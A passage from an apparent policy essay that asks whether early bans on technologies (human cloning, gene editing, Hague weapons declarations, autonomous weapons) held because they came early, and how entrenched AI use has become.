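Later writers often overstate how fully the law prohibits human cloning. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer*, a 2020 scientific review, lists the United States among the countries that prohibit reproductive cloning and says the UN banned human cloning in all forms. In fact, the United States has no federal ban, and the UN vote was divided and non-binding.

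### What stayed legal

None of these measures stopped people cloning animals. Scientists produced a cloned cat in 2001, a horse in 2003 and a dog in 2005. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that meat and milk from cloned cattle, pigs and goats were as safe as food from other animals. Breeders use cloning mainly to copy prize animals for breeding. Polo players also took it up, and in 2016 the Argentine player Adolfo Cambiaso rode six clones of a single mare in one championship final. An American company clones dogs and cats for about $50,000 each.

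Research cloning also continued, but in fewer places. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* notes that Britain authorised it in 2001 and that Sweden, China and Israel did not oppose it, while France, Germany and Canada banned the creation of cloned embryos altogether. IAP, a network of the world's science academies, asked governments to ban reproductive cloning worldwide and exempt research cloning.

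The research proved difficult even where it was lawful. A South Korean team led by Hwang Woo-suk claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, but the results were fraudulent. Scientists in Oregon succeeded in obtaining such cells in 2013. By then many laboratories had turned instead to reprogramming adult cells to behave like embryonic ones, which does not require making an embryo.

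Because these uses were permitted, the skills needed to clone a mammal spread after the ban. A government enforcing a cloning law in 2025 faced many more people who knew how to do nuclear transfer than one in 1997 did. If the ban still held, it cannot have depended on keeping the technique rare.

### Was human cloning ever ready?

Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts to combine a cell with an emptied egg. For another two decades, researchers failed to clone monkeys, which are much closer to humans, by the same method. In January 2018 a team at the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai reported in the journal *Cell* that it had cloned two long-tailed macaques, the first primates cloned this way.

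The team transferred 79 embryos made with cells from a macaque fetus to 21 surrogate mothers, which led to six pregnancies and two healthy infants. It also transferred 181 embryos made with cells from adult macaques to 42 surrogates, which led to 22 pregnancies and two live births, but both infants died soon afterwards. The adult results are more relevant to human cloning, because someone who wanted to copy himself or a living relative would have to use cells from a person already born. With similar results, a human cloning clinic in 2018 would have needed dozens of women as surrogates, almost all of their pregnancies would have failed, and no child would have survived.

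The obstacle may be shrinking. In 2024 researchers in Shanghai described a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. Because placental defects cause many cloning failures, they had given the embryo placental tissue from a second embryo made by fertilisation. One animal does not show that a doctor could offer the procedure responsibly.

Some people claimed to have cloned a human long before this. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It never let independent scientists compare her DNA with the supposed donor's, which would have quickly shown whether she was a clone. The Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori also offered no proof for his claim in 2002 that women were pregnant with clones. Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, repeats the usual view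 that nobody has ever cloned a person. Lin is an engineer, not a specialist in cloning, but no scientific evidence contradicts this view. A secret birth is possible in principle, but a team would have had to overcome the problems seen in monkeys and then keep quiet about it.

Human reproductive cloning has not reached a confirmed prototype on the scale from research to reliance, so Premise 1 is correct for it in every sense of "before use". The premise would be false of nuclear transfer in general, which some farmers, polo teams and laboratories now use.

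### What the timing explains

No government has had to shut down a human cloning business, for at least three reasons. The procedure had no users, no industry had formed around it, and it was too dangerous to offer. The early bans relate to each of these reasons differently.

The early laws probably had little to do with the lack of users. The people most likely to want a clone are those who cannot have a genetically related child in any other way, and IVF and donated eggs or sperm already meet most of the demand from infertile couples. Barnett and colleagues make a similar point about states, which have no competitive reason to hurry. Demand might have grown if cloning had worked, as IVF was controversial before the first birth in 1978 and became ordinary medicine afterwards. The Center for Genetics and Society reported that some advocates of cloning wanted a birth before a global ban so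 that opposition would weaken. If they were right about public opinion, the early laws mattered by making a first birth less likely.

Timing better explains the lack of a human cloning industry. Investors have little reason to fund a clinic that would be a crime to operate in Britain, Japan or Australia, and without clinics there is no industry to lobby against a ban. The British Act of 2001 faced no such lobby. But timing can't fully explain why no credible clinic opened in the American states that for years had no cloning law, even though companies nearby were cloning animals for money. The federal regulator's claim of authority may have deterred some people, and the failure rate would have deterred most of the others.

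The danger of the procedure comes from the biology of the embryo, so it does not depend on whether or when countries passed laws. Langlois observes that people on both sides of the ethical debate mostly agreed that an attempt would be unethical on safety grounds alone. The danger also helps explain why the bans could be early, since the technique worked so badly that governments had years to legislate. Premise 2 may therefore have part of the causation backwards for cloning, because the same technical difficulty gave governments time to act and left them with little to enforce.

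A safe procedure would test the bans much better, because only law and moral objection could then stop someone from offering human cloning to willing customers. No government has faced that situation.

### The gene-edited children of 2018

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA so that any resulting person can pass the change on, came closer to that situation. Governments had prohibited it early too. The European convention of 1997 forbids interventions meant to alter the genome of a person's descendants, and the British rule on permitted embryos excludes gene-edited ones. Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden clinics to alter embryos' genes for reproduction since 2003.

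In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Scientists around the world condemned the work as reckless, partly because doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children. Several called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing, as biologists had done for some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974.

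In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. His breach of the rules on gene editing led China to amend its criminal law to cover cloning as well as editing. Since March 2021, anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo can face up to seven years in prison.

Other countries mostly kept their prohibitions. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had laws, guidelines or other policies relevant to editing embryos, eggs or sperm. Seventy-five of them prohibited starting a pregnancy with a modified embryo, and none explicitly permitted it. South Africa wavered in 2024, when its research ethics council issued guidelines on heritable editing that *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* describes as a short-lived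 experiment. Part of the argument there is over whether a section of the National Health Act titled as a ban on reproductive cloning also forbids editing, because it mentions manipulating genetic material in embryos.

The bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing both came early, and many laws contain both, so timing cannot explain why the editing ban was broken and the cloning ban apparently was not. A better explanation is that cloning a child is harder. He Jiankui could edit ordinary IVF embryos, which have a reasonable chance of becoming a baby, and he needed only a handful of couples. Someone trying to clone a child would have to find far more women and expect nearly all the pregnancies to fail. Editing also had a medical purpose that he could present to patients, however poor his justification was.

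The ban on editing survived the breach. No other scientist is known to have repeated the experiment, and no clinic openly offers the procedure. The three births came from one team using a prototype that was far from deployment, so the authorities could stop the work by prosecuting a few people.

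## Early bans that failed, lapsed or came too late

The laser protocol and the cloning laws both came early and have both held so far, so we cannot tell from them alone whether they held because they were early. Testing premise 2 requires comparing them with early bans that failed and late bans that lasted. The oldest examples of both kinds come from the same peace conference.

### The Hague declarations of 1899

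In 1899 delegates from 26 states met at The Hague at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II of Russia. They failed to agree on general limits on armaments but adopted three declarations on particular weapons. Two covered weapons that no army yet used effectively.

The balloon declaration prohibited launching projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of similar nature" for five years. Delegates had at first favoured a permanent ban, but William Crozier, a US Army captain, persuaded them to add the time limit. He argued that the balloons of the day could not be steered and would drop their bombs at random, but that a better aircraft might one day strike at decisive points and shorten a war. His argument is an example of the reluctance to give up an unknown advantage that Scharre and Lamberth describe.

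The first Hague conference's ban on bombing from the air had lapsed by 1905. At a second conference in 1907, states renewed it until the close of a third, which never met. But by then the Wright brothers had flown and Germany had working airships. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign the renewal. An Italian airman dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya in November 1911, and German airships began bombing English towns in January 1915.

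The gas declaration had no expiry date. Its parties agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Like the balloon declaration, it applied only in wars between its parties and stopped binding them once a non-party joined the fighting. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, objected that nobody had developed such a shell, so delegates could not know how cruel it would be. He also saw no reason to think suffocating soldiers was worse than drowning sailors by torpedoing their ship.

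Germany did join, but its army first worked around the wording. In October 1914 German gunners fired shells that combined a chemical irritant with shrapnel, so spreading gas was not their "sole object". On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from more than 5,000 cylinders, and the wind carried it to the French lines. Defenders of the attack pointed out that a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain also released chlorine from cylinders at Loos that September. Both sides later fired shells filled with poison gas, which the declaration plainly forbade.

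The laser protocol avoids one of these gaps, since it covers a weapon even if blinding is only one of its functions. But tighter wording would probably not have saved the gas declaration. Armies stuck in trenches were desperate to break through, and they later used gas in ways the declaration clearly banned.

The third declaration prohibited bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body. The ban came after Britain had already issued such bullets to its troops in India and used them in Sudan. Britain opposed the declaration in 1899 but joined it in 1907, and armies have largely kept to it since. It was the only one of the three declarations that banned a weapon in regular service, and the only one that lasted, probably because ordinary bullets served armies almost as well.

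The later history of gas also counts against premise 2, because states complied better with the ban that followed mass use than with the one that preceded it. They prohibited the use of gas again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, after gas had caused more than a million casualties. Italy broke that ban in Ethiopia and Japan broke it in China, but the main European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, though fear of retaliation explains much of their restraint.

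### Halts that ended and halts that lasted

Some moratoria end within a few years, while others become permanent bans. If restraint lasted because it began early, most early moratoria should have become permanent bans.

| Halt | Was the activity already under way? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | In a few laboratories | Scientists replaced the halt with safety rules in 1975 |
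| Health reports from the genetic testing company 23andMe, United States, 2013 | Yes, on sale to the public | The regulator allowed some reports again from 2015 |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | Yes, in 21 projects | The government lifted the halt in 2017 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Yes, after about 300 explosions | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
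| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | No | Many countries made the prohibition permanent |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors, 2011 | Yes, supplying electricity | A three-month halt grew into a full phase-out |

Some early halts lasted and others did not, and the same is true of late ones. The recombinant DNA moratorium was about as early as the first cloning laws, but it lasted less than a year. The halts on nuclear tests and German reactors came after years of use and became permanent, though the test moratorium broke down at first.

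In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to hold off on two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have inserted DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The request was voluntary, and no one is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made these recommendations conditions of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents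 did not happen.

The gain-of-function research that concerned the US government makes a virus more dangerous or more contagious in order to study it. In October 2014 the government stopped funding such work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The National Institutes of Health later let ten of the 21 affected projects continue. It lifted the halt in December 2017, when the government introduced a review panel for risky proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a new policy.

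The organisers of both halts wanted time to work out safety rules and lifted the halts when they had some, so neither was a failed ban. In both cases, scientists expected valuable results soon, and the people who wanted to continue had a strong say in the decision and could name conditions that would make the work acceptable. Many opponents of human cloning, by contrast, object to the result itself, so better laboratory procedures would not change their minds. Nuclear testing is different again, because the 1963 treaty still let governments develop their weapons by testing underground.

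Six entries are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a random sample. But conditions for resuming plausibly matter, which bears on proposals to pause AI development. Since there is no agreed way to prove that an advanced model is safe, a pause that required such proof could last much longer than its supporters intended.

### The campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons is the closest parallel to the laser negotiations. It took place under the same treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and many of the same organisations led it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, started in April 2013 and called for a preemptive ban. That November, the convention's parties agreed to hold informal talks in May 2014.

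The coalition took the laser protocol as its model from the start. Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), a memo for delegates to those first talks, asserted that preemptive bans were not new and could work. It cited the laser protocol and the 1868 ban on exploding bullets, but not the balloon and gas declarations. The memo also reported that Sweden and its allies had limited their proposal to weapons aimed at people, after the United States objected that a wider ban might affect lasers used for guidance. According to the memo, this concession allowed many major military powers to accept the protocol. That explanation depends on the ban's narrow scope, so it would apply equally to a late ban.

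In its 2015 memorandum, Human Rights Watch argued that the concerns behind the laser protocol applied at least as strongly to autonomous weapons. Opponents of blinding lasers had appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision dating from the 1899 Hague conference. It says that where no treaty covers a case, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch thought that letting a machine decide whom to kill offended public conscience in the same way. It also expected autonomous weapons to be a much greater threat to civilians than lasers, because they would struggle to tell civilians from fighters or to weigh civilian harm against military gain.

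The memorandum's argument about proliferation appealed more to governments' self-interest. The Red Cross had warned in 1995 that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Experts at its 1991 meeting expected rich countries to keep their lead in such weapons for at most 20 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch believed the prospect of proliferation had helped persuade armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had blinding lasers than if everyone did. It drew a parallel with a July 2015 open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

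Human Rights Watch proposed that states agree to start negotiations in December 2016 and conclude a protocol within one or two years. That month, states set up a group of governmental experts that could discuss the subject but not negotiate a treaty.

### Crootof's and Watts's objections

Crootof's reply to Human Rights Watch draws partly on Sean Watts, another law professor, who compared weapons that were easy to regulate with weapons that were hard to regulate and treated military effectiveness as one of the main differences. Blinding lasers looked easy to regulate by that standard, because they added little to what armies could already do and commanders who wanted to impair an enemy's sight could still use dazzlers.

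Autonomous weapons have no such easy replacement. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, which is too little time to approve each shot. A drone that finds its own target can keep flying after the enemy jams its radio link, while a remotely controlled one may be lost. If Crootof and Watts are right, campaigners could have started years earlier and met much the same resistance.

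Their objection is strong, but it relies partly on hindsight. In 1995 the US Army thought its rifle-mounted laser useful enough to order. Blinding lasers may seem useless today partly because armies never had the chance to develop tactics for them. Stigma also lowers a weapon's value, since commanders gain less from one that would embarrass their government. Still, the Pentagon gave up the laser within weeks and did not need to replace it, which suggests the weapon was never very important to the Army.

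### What armies have fielded since

Some autonomous weapons are much older than the campaign to restrict them. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites antipersonnel mines and ship defences that fire at incoming missiles automatically. In *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, an interview carried by Head Topics, he says he is more worried about offensive weapons that search for targets. These include munitions that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar and then dive onto it, even if the radar stands on a building that civilians also use.

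Evidence about weapons that hunt people is less clear. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had killed anyone while operating without that connection. In November 2026, activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in some conflicts, though not widely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Experts cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* saw no evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous lethal weapons. They distinguished these from the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza, which remain under human control.

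These accounts conflict partly because outsiders can't see whether a person or a program chose the target. Video of a drone strike looks much the same in either case. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always reveal how far people were involved in a particular attack. A ban might still be preemptive in 2026 by the strictest definition, but it was already too late in 2015 by the one Crootof used.

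### The 2026 talks

The expert group held discussions for years before it began drafting. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed negotiating a treaty as early as 2018. In 2023 parties to the convention asked the group to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the drafting. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for the text as a basis for negotiations grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. The group then adopted its final text. Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for starting negotiations but thought the report understated the progress made.

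In October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China. The convention's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. The United States proposed non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to draft.

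Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says they wanted to finish within a year and that Russian objections defeated the plan after an all-night session. On 21 November the conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The group may still recommend a binding protocol, but thirteen years after the campaign began, states had not agreed to negotiate one.

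The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement. This rule allowed Russia to block one on autonomous weapons, but it can't explain why blinding lasers were banned and autonomous weapons were not, because the same rule applied at the 1995 conference on lasers. The United States dropped its opposition to a laser protocol before that conference opened, but neither it nor Russia made a similar change on autonomous weapons.

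The ICRC has not persuaded them either, although its proposal is narrower than the ban campaigners first wanted. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and only restrict the rest. The concession on lasers similarly limited that ban to weapons aimed at people. It may have succeeded because armies had little use for lasers that blind soldiers, whereas several governments want autonomous weapons that can find and kill them.

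It is unclear whether states missed a real opportunity. Cordula Droege, also of the ICRC, warns in *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* (The News International) that without regulation it will be much harder to "put the genie back in the bottle". She is probably right that delay has made a ban harder to achieve, since armies have bought more of these systems and learned to fight with them. But the powers whose agreement mattered most were already opposed in 2018. A treaty in 2016 would have required at least one of them to reverse its position, as the Pentagon did on lasers, and there is little sign that any was close to doing so.

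### How much timing explains

Premise 2 claims that an early ban is both easier to adopt and more likely to hold. The autonomous weapons campaign counts against relying on the first claim, because campaigners began before the weapons they feared existed and still got no treaty. States adopted the gas declaration before anyone had the weapon, but armies on both sides broke it in the First World War, which counts against the second claim.

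Acting early is therefore not enough to make a ban succeed, and the bans on expanding bullets and atmospheric nuclear tests show that it isn't necessary either. It does help, though. Britain outlawed human cloning and the Pentagon cancelled its laser rifle before anyone depended on either technology. An early ban also prevents an industry from growing up to defend the technology. These are good reasons for governments to act early where they can, but they do not show that the successful early bans worked *because* they were early.

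Low usefulness explains more of the cases than narrow scope does. It fits lasers, human cloning and the balloon declaration, which countries abandoned as aircraft improved. However, people often judge a technology's usefulness after seeing whether the ban held, which weakens the explanation. Narrow scope made the laser protocol acceptable, but the gas declaration was narrow too, and its narrow wording gave the German army its first excuses for using gas.

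The availability of alternatives fits the cases best as an explanation of why some bans held and others failed. Armies that gave up expanding bullets had ordinary ones, and governments that stopped atmospheric tests could test underground. Dazzlers remained lawful after 1995, and most infertile couples could turn to IVF. By contrast, generals on the Western Front in 1915 had no other good way to break through a trench line, and a drone pilot facing heavy jamming has few alternatives today. This is a judgement based on roughly ten well-known cases, several of which have more than one plausible explanation.

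If alternatives matter more than timing, the argument that it is too late to restrain AI loses its second premise, but its conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Someone who doubts the laser and cloning precedents could say that AI is far more useful than either technology and much harder to replace. That objection would have applied equally before anyone had deployed AI. It would also be weaker against a ban that covered only more capable models, because people could keep using the ones they already have.

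## How a technology becomes hard to remove, and how far AI has gone

Premise 3 is that AI is already entrenched. A billion or more people use AI every week, but that alone doesn't prove it, because many of them might be able to stop without losing much. Technologies tend to become harder to give up over time, for reasons that economists and political scientists have studied in older technologies.

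### Rising returns to adoption

Some technologies become more useful to each user as more people adopt them. *Path dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of railway track. A gauge is more useful to a railway if connecting lines use it too. Manufacturers also learn from experience, so a popular machine tends to improve faster than an unpopular one.

The economist Brian Arthur built the standard model of how a technology becomes hard to remove. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he showed that an economy can settle on a technology that is not the best available, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may then fail to dislodge it.

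In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each must pick A or B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains a little for each earlier user who picked the same technology. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the condition under which someone who prefers B will pick A anyway:

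n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, b − a is how much more this user likes B, and s is how much she gains from each earlier adopter of the technology she chooses. If she prefers B by 10 units and gains 0.1 units per earlier adopter, she picks A once it leads by more than 100 adopters (10 / 0.1).

Until one technology gets that far ahead, the lead moves up or down at random, with equal odds, as each adopter chooses. If the two groups have equally strong preferences, it takes about 10,000 adopters on average for either technology to reach that point. After that, every new adopter picks the leader, even those who would otherwise have preferred the other technology, so the lead keeps growing.

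When A leads by 500 users, the earlier adopters add 50 units to its advantage. A user who prefers B by 10 units would then need a payment of more than 40 units to choose B, and a user who prefers A by 10 units would need more than 60. At the start, 15 units would have been enough for either of them, but now it would change nobody's choice. To bring the lead back down to 100, a government would have to get 400 users in a row to choose B, which illustrates the late side of Collingridge's dilemma.

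An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), compares the process to drivers on an island who have just acquired cars and have no rule about which side of the road to use. Once most of them keep to one side, a small payment will not persuade any single driver to switch. But a law can move everyone at once, as Sweden's did in 1967 when the country switched from driving on the left to the right. Similarly, a ban can do what a subsidy cannot, because the people it moves to the other technology make that technology more useful to each other.

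Arthur's model does not cover the harder case, in which users have no other technology to move to, because he assumes that their old equipment has worn out and that they must adopt one technology or the other. Suppose that A has 600 adopters and B has 100, and that the same user values A at 40 units and B at 50 before counting anyone else. Counting the other adopters, A gives her 100 units and B gives her 60. If A is banned, she loses 40 units if B is available and all 100 if it is not.

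The model therefore fits a ban on one AI product better than a ban on AI as a whole. A firm that loses access to one company's AI system can usually buy a rival's. If a government banned all such systems, the firm would have to go back to search engines, older software and its own staff, and its loss would depend on how well they could still do the work.

### Sunk investment, lost skills and systems built on top

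Some of the money people invest in a technology is sunk, meaning they cannot recover it by putting the asset to another use. The owner of a power station will keep running it as long as its income covers fuel and wages, even if building the same station again would make no sense. A rule that closes the station early deprives the owner of a working asset, so the owner has good reason to resist the rule or demand compensation.

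People also lose the skills they would need to go back, and stop making the alternatives. Arthur uses the QWERTY keyboard to show how habits accumulate. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop his typewriter from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, so it survived long after the jams were gone. Economists still argue about how often people get stuck with a worse technology. But QWERTY is hard to replace whether or not it is worse, because so many people have learned it.

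Other systems may also come to depend on the technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses how factories adopted electricity. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to show how slowly a technology spreads, but it also suggests when a technology becomes hard to remove. A factory designed around electricity would have had to be rebuilt to run without it, whereas one that had only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor could have switched back.

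Finally, the people who profit from a technology organise to protect it. Pierson (2000), a political scientist, argued that politics can have increasing returns much as markets do, so that an arrangement becomes harder to change the longer it lasts. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, applied the idea to fossil fuels. He argued that energy technology and the institutions around it developed together and entrenched each other, causing both policy and market failures. He also cited a claim that groups likely to lose from climate policy were using scientific uncertainty in their own interest. On this view, a government's own agencies and laws may have developed around the technology it wants to remove.

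### A model of when to adopt

A society has a reason to adopt a technology slowly if it may be unable to give it up. Under particular assumptions, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) worked out how slowly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*.

In the model, the economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the model treats as a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely. If it does happen, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they go on causing harm. The more capable the technology has become, the greater the harm.

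A sector should adopt the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen, and η is the probability that the sector will be unable to switch back. The argument for waiting depends entirely on irreversibility, because if η were zero, the right-hand side would be zero and every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

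Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20% chance of ever causing a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. They assume that a sector using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and that the yearly damage would be one to five times what a sector produces. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one will ever come falls to about 8%. Sectors where the damage would be small adopt the technology first, and the more dangerous ones wait. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

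If the technology improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. With these numbers, the safest sectors adopt it sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer. A technology that improves faster would also do more damage in a disaster, and its benefits lie further in the future, so delaying it sacrifices relatively little. Private firms will adopt too early if they bear only part of the harm. In the model, the better policy is to tax their use of the technology or keep it out of the riskiest sectors for a time.

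Acemoglu and Lensman's argument depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. They defend this by saying that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, though they concede that early adoption might help people learn. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators learn about harms by watching AI in use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for fast adoption is stronger if adoption can be undone. Experience with chatbots gives Gans some support. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not foreseen. But that failure did little damage,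 and learning by experience is a poor plan when the first failure could be a catastrophe.

The model's other assumption is irreversibility. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the one-in-two figure as an illustration and did not measure it. They suggest that schools may find it impossible to roll back chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils learn less with them. But France and the Netherlands banned phones from classrooms years after most pupils had one, so a rollback may be possible for chatbots too. The model explains why entrenchment would matter, but it is not evidence that AI is entrenched.

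### Copying is harder to stop than invention

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, gives another reason to act early. He claims that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent proliferation. Most new work in an industry happens in one or a few cities. These clusters are hard to build, and if regulation destroys one, it usually does not reappear in another country. Once a technology exists, however, other countries can copy the design and see that it is worth having.

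The claim is plausible, though the history of nuclear weapons only partly supports it. Only about ten countries have them, far fewer than could build them, so governments have slowed proliferation. Nuclear weapons are easier to restrict than software because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and hide.

Heninger acknowledges that an AI system is easy to transmit once it exists. Several companies have published the weights of their models, the numbers that a model consists of after training, and anyone may have kept a copy. No government could recall every copy, so published models can no longer be removed completely. A government could still greatly reduce their use by stopping most people from using the largest ones, which need expensive and conspicuous data centres.

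### What people would accept to give AI up

The best estimates of what AI is worth to its users come from asking them how much money they would take to go without it. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues ran online choice experiments in July 2025 and March 2026 that offered representative samples of American adults money to give up AI chatbots for a month.

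The average amount that users would accept to give up generative AI for a month rose from $98 to $124.50. The median rose from $3.40 to $11.40, meaning that half of users would now accept $11.40 or less. Over the same period, the number of adult users in the United States rose from 98 million to 115 million. *What is Generative AI Worth?* multiplies the average by the number of users and by twelve months to put the total annual benefit to consumers at $172 billion, up from $116 billion. This total excludes what users pay for subscriptions because, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains, someone who gives up a product also saves its price.

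Half of American users would give up every chatbot for a month in exchange for the price of a modest lunch. The average is eleven times higher than this median because a minority would want far more. If everyone valued AI as the median user does, the total value would be about $16 billion. Most of the benefit that a ban would take away therefore belongs to a fairly small group of heavy users, who are also the people most likely to object.

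These figures are an imperfect measure of what people would lose under a ban. They are too low because people can postpone some tasks for a month but not forever, and because someone who gives up AI alone can still ask a friend to look something up with it. They could also be too high, because some people may want a high price out of worry that colleagues or classmates who kept using AI would get ahead of them. A ban on everyone would remove that worry.

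Casual use at home may also explain the low median. UCLA Anderson Review notes that surveys as late as November 2025 found Americans more likely to use generative AI for personal research than at work. A person who asks a chatbot about a leaking tap can go back to watching a repair video. But the median more than tripled in eight months, so a survey in 2027 could produce a very different result.

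### Firms, revenue and data centres

Most American firms do not yet report using AI, but the share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months in a US Census Bureau survey, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably higher, because a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank.

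Large companies have gone further. McKinsey, a consulting firm, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, often with access to a company's files and software. Agents are harder to remove than chatbots that employees only consult, because a firm has to connect agents to its other systems and arrange its work around them. For example, a firm that uses an agent to process invoices would need another way to process them before it could stop using the agent.

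The same survey contains one of the better arguments that AI is not yet deeply entrenched. Only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their earnings, the same share as a year before, so most could presumably drop it without a visible loss. This inference could be wrong, since a firm may save time that its accounts do not show, or may have to match its competitors' use of AI to keep its profits level. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that business in general already depends on AI.

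The companies that sell AI, by contrast, have large revenues. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. Annualised revenue scales a recent period up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than revenue over the past twelve months. Even if both reported figures are somewhat too high, customers are paying these two companies far more than most people would have guessed in 2024.

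Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* count reported by Tom's Hardware. Most of the money is for data centres and their equipment. In July, Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon and Alphabet had raised their plans again.

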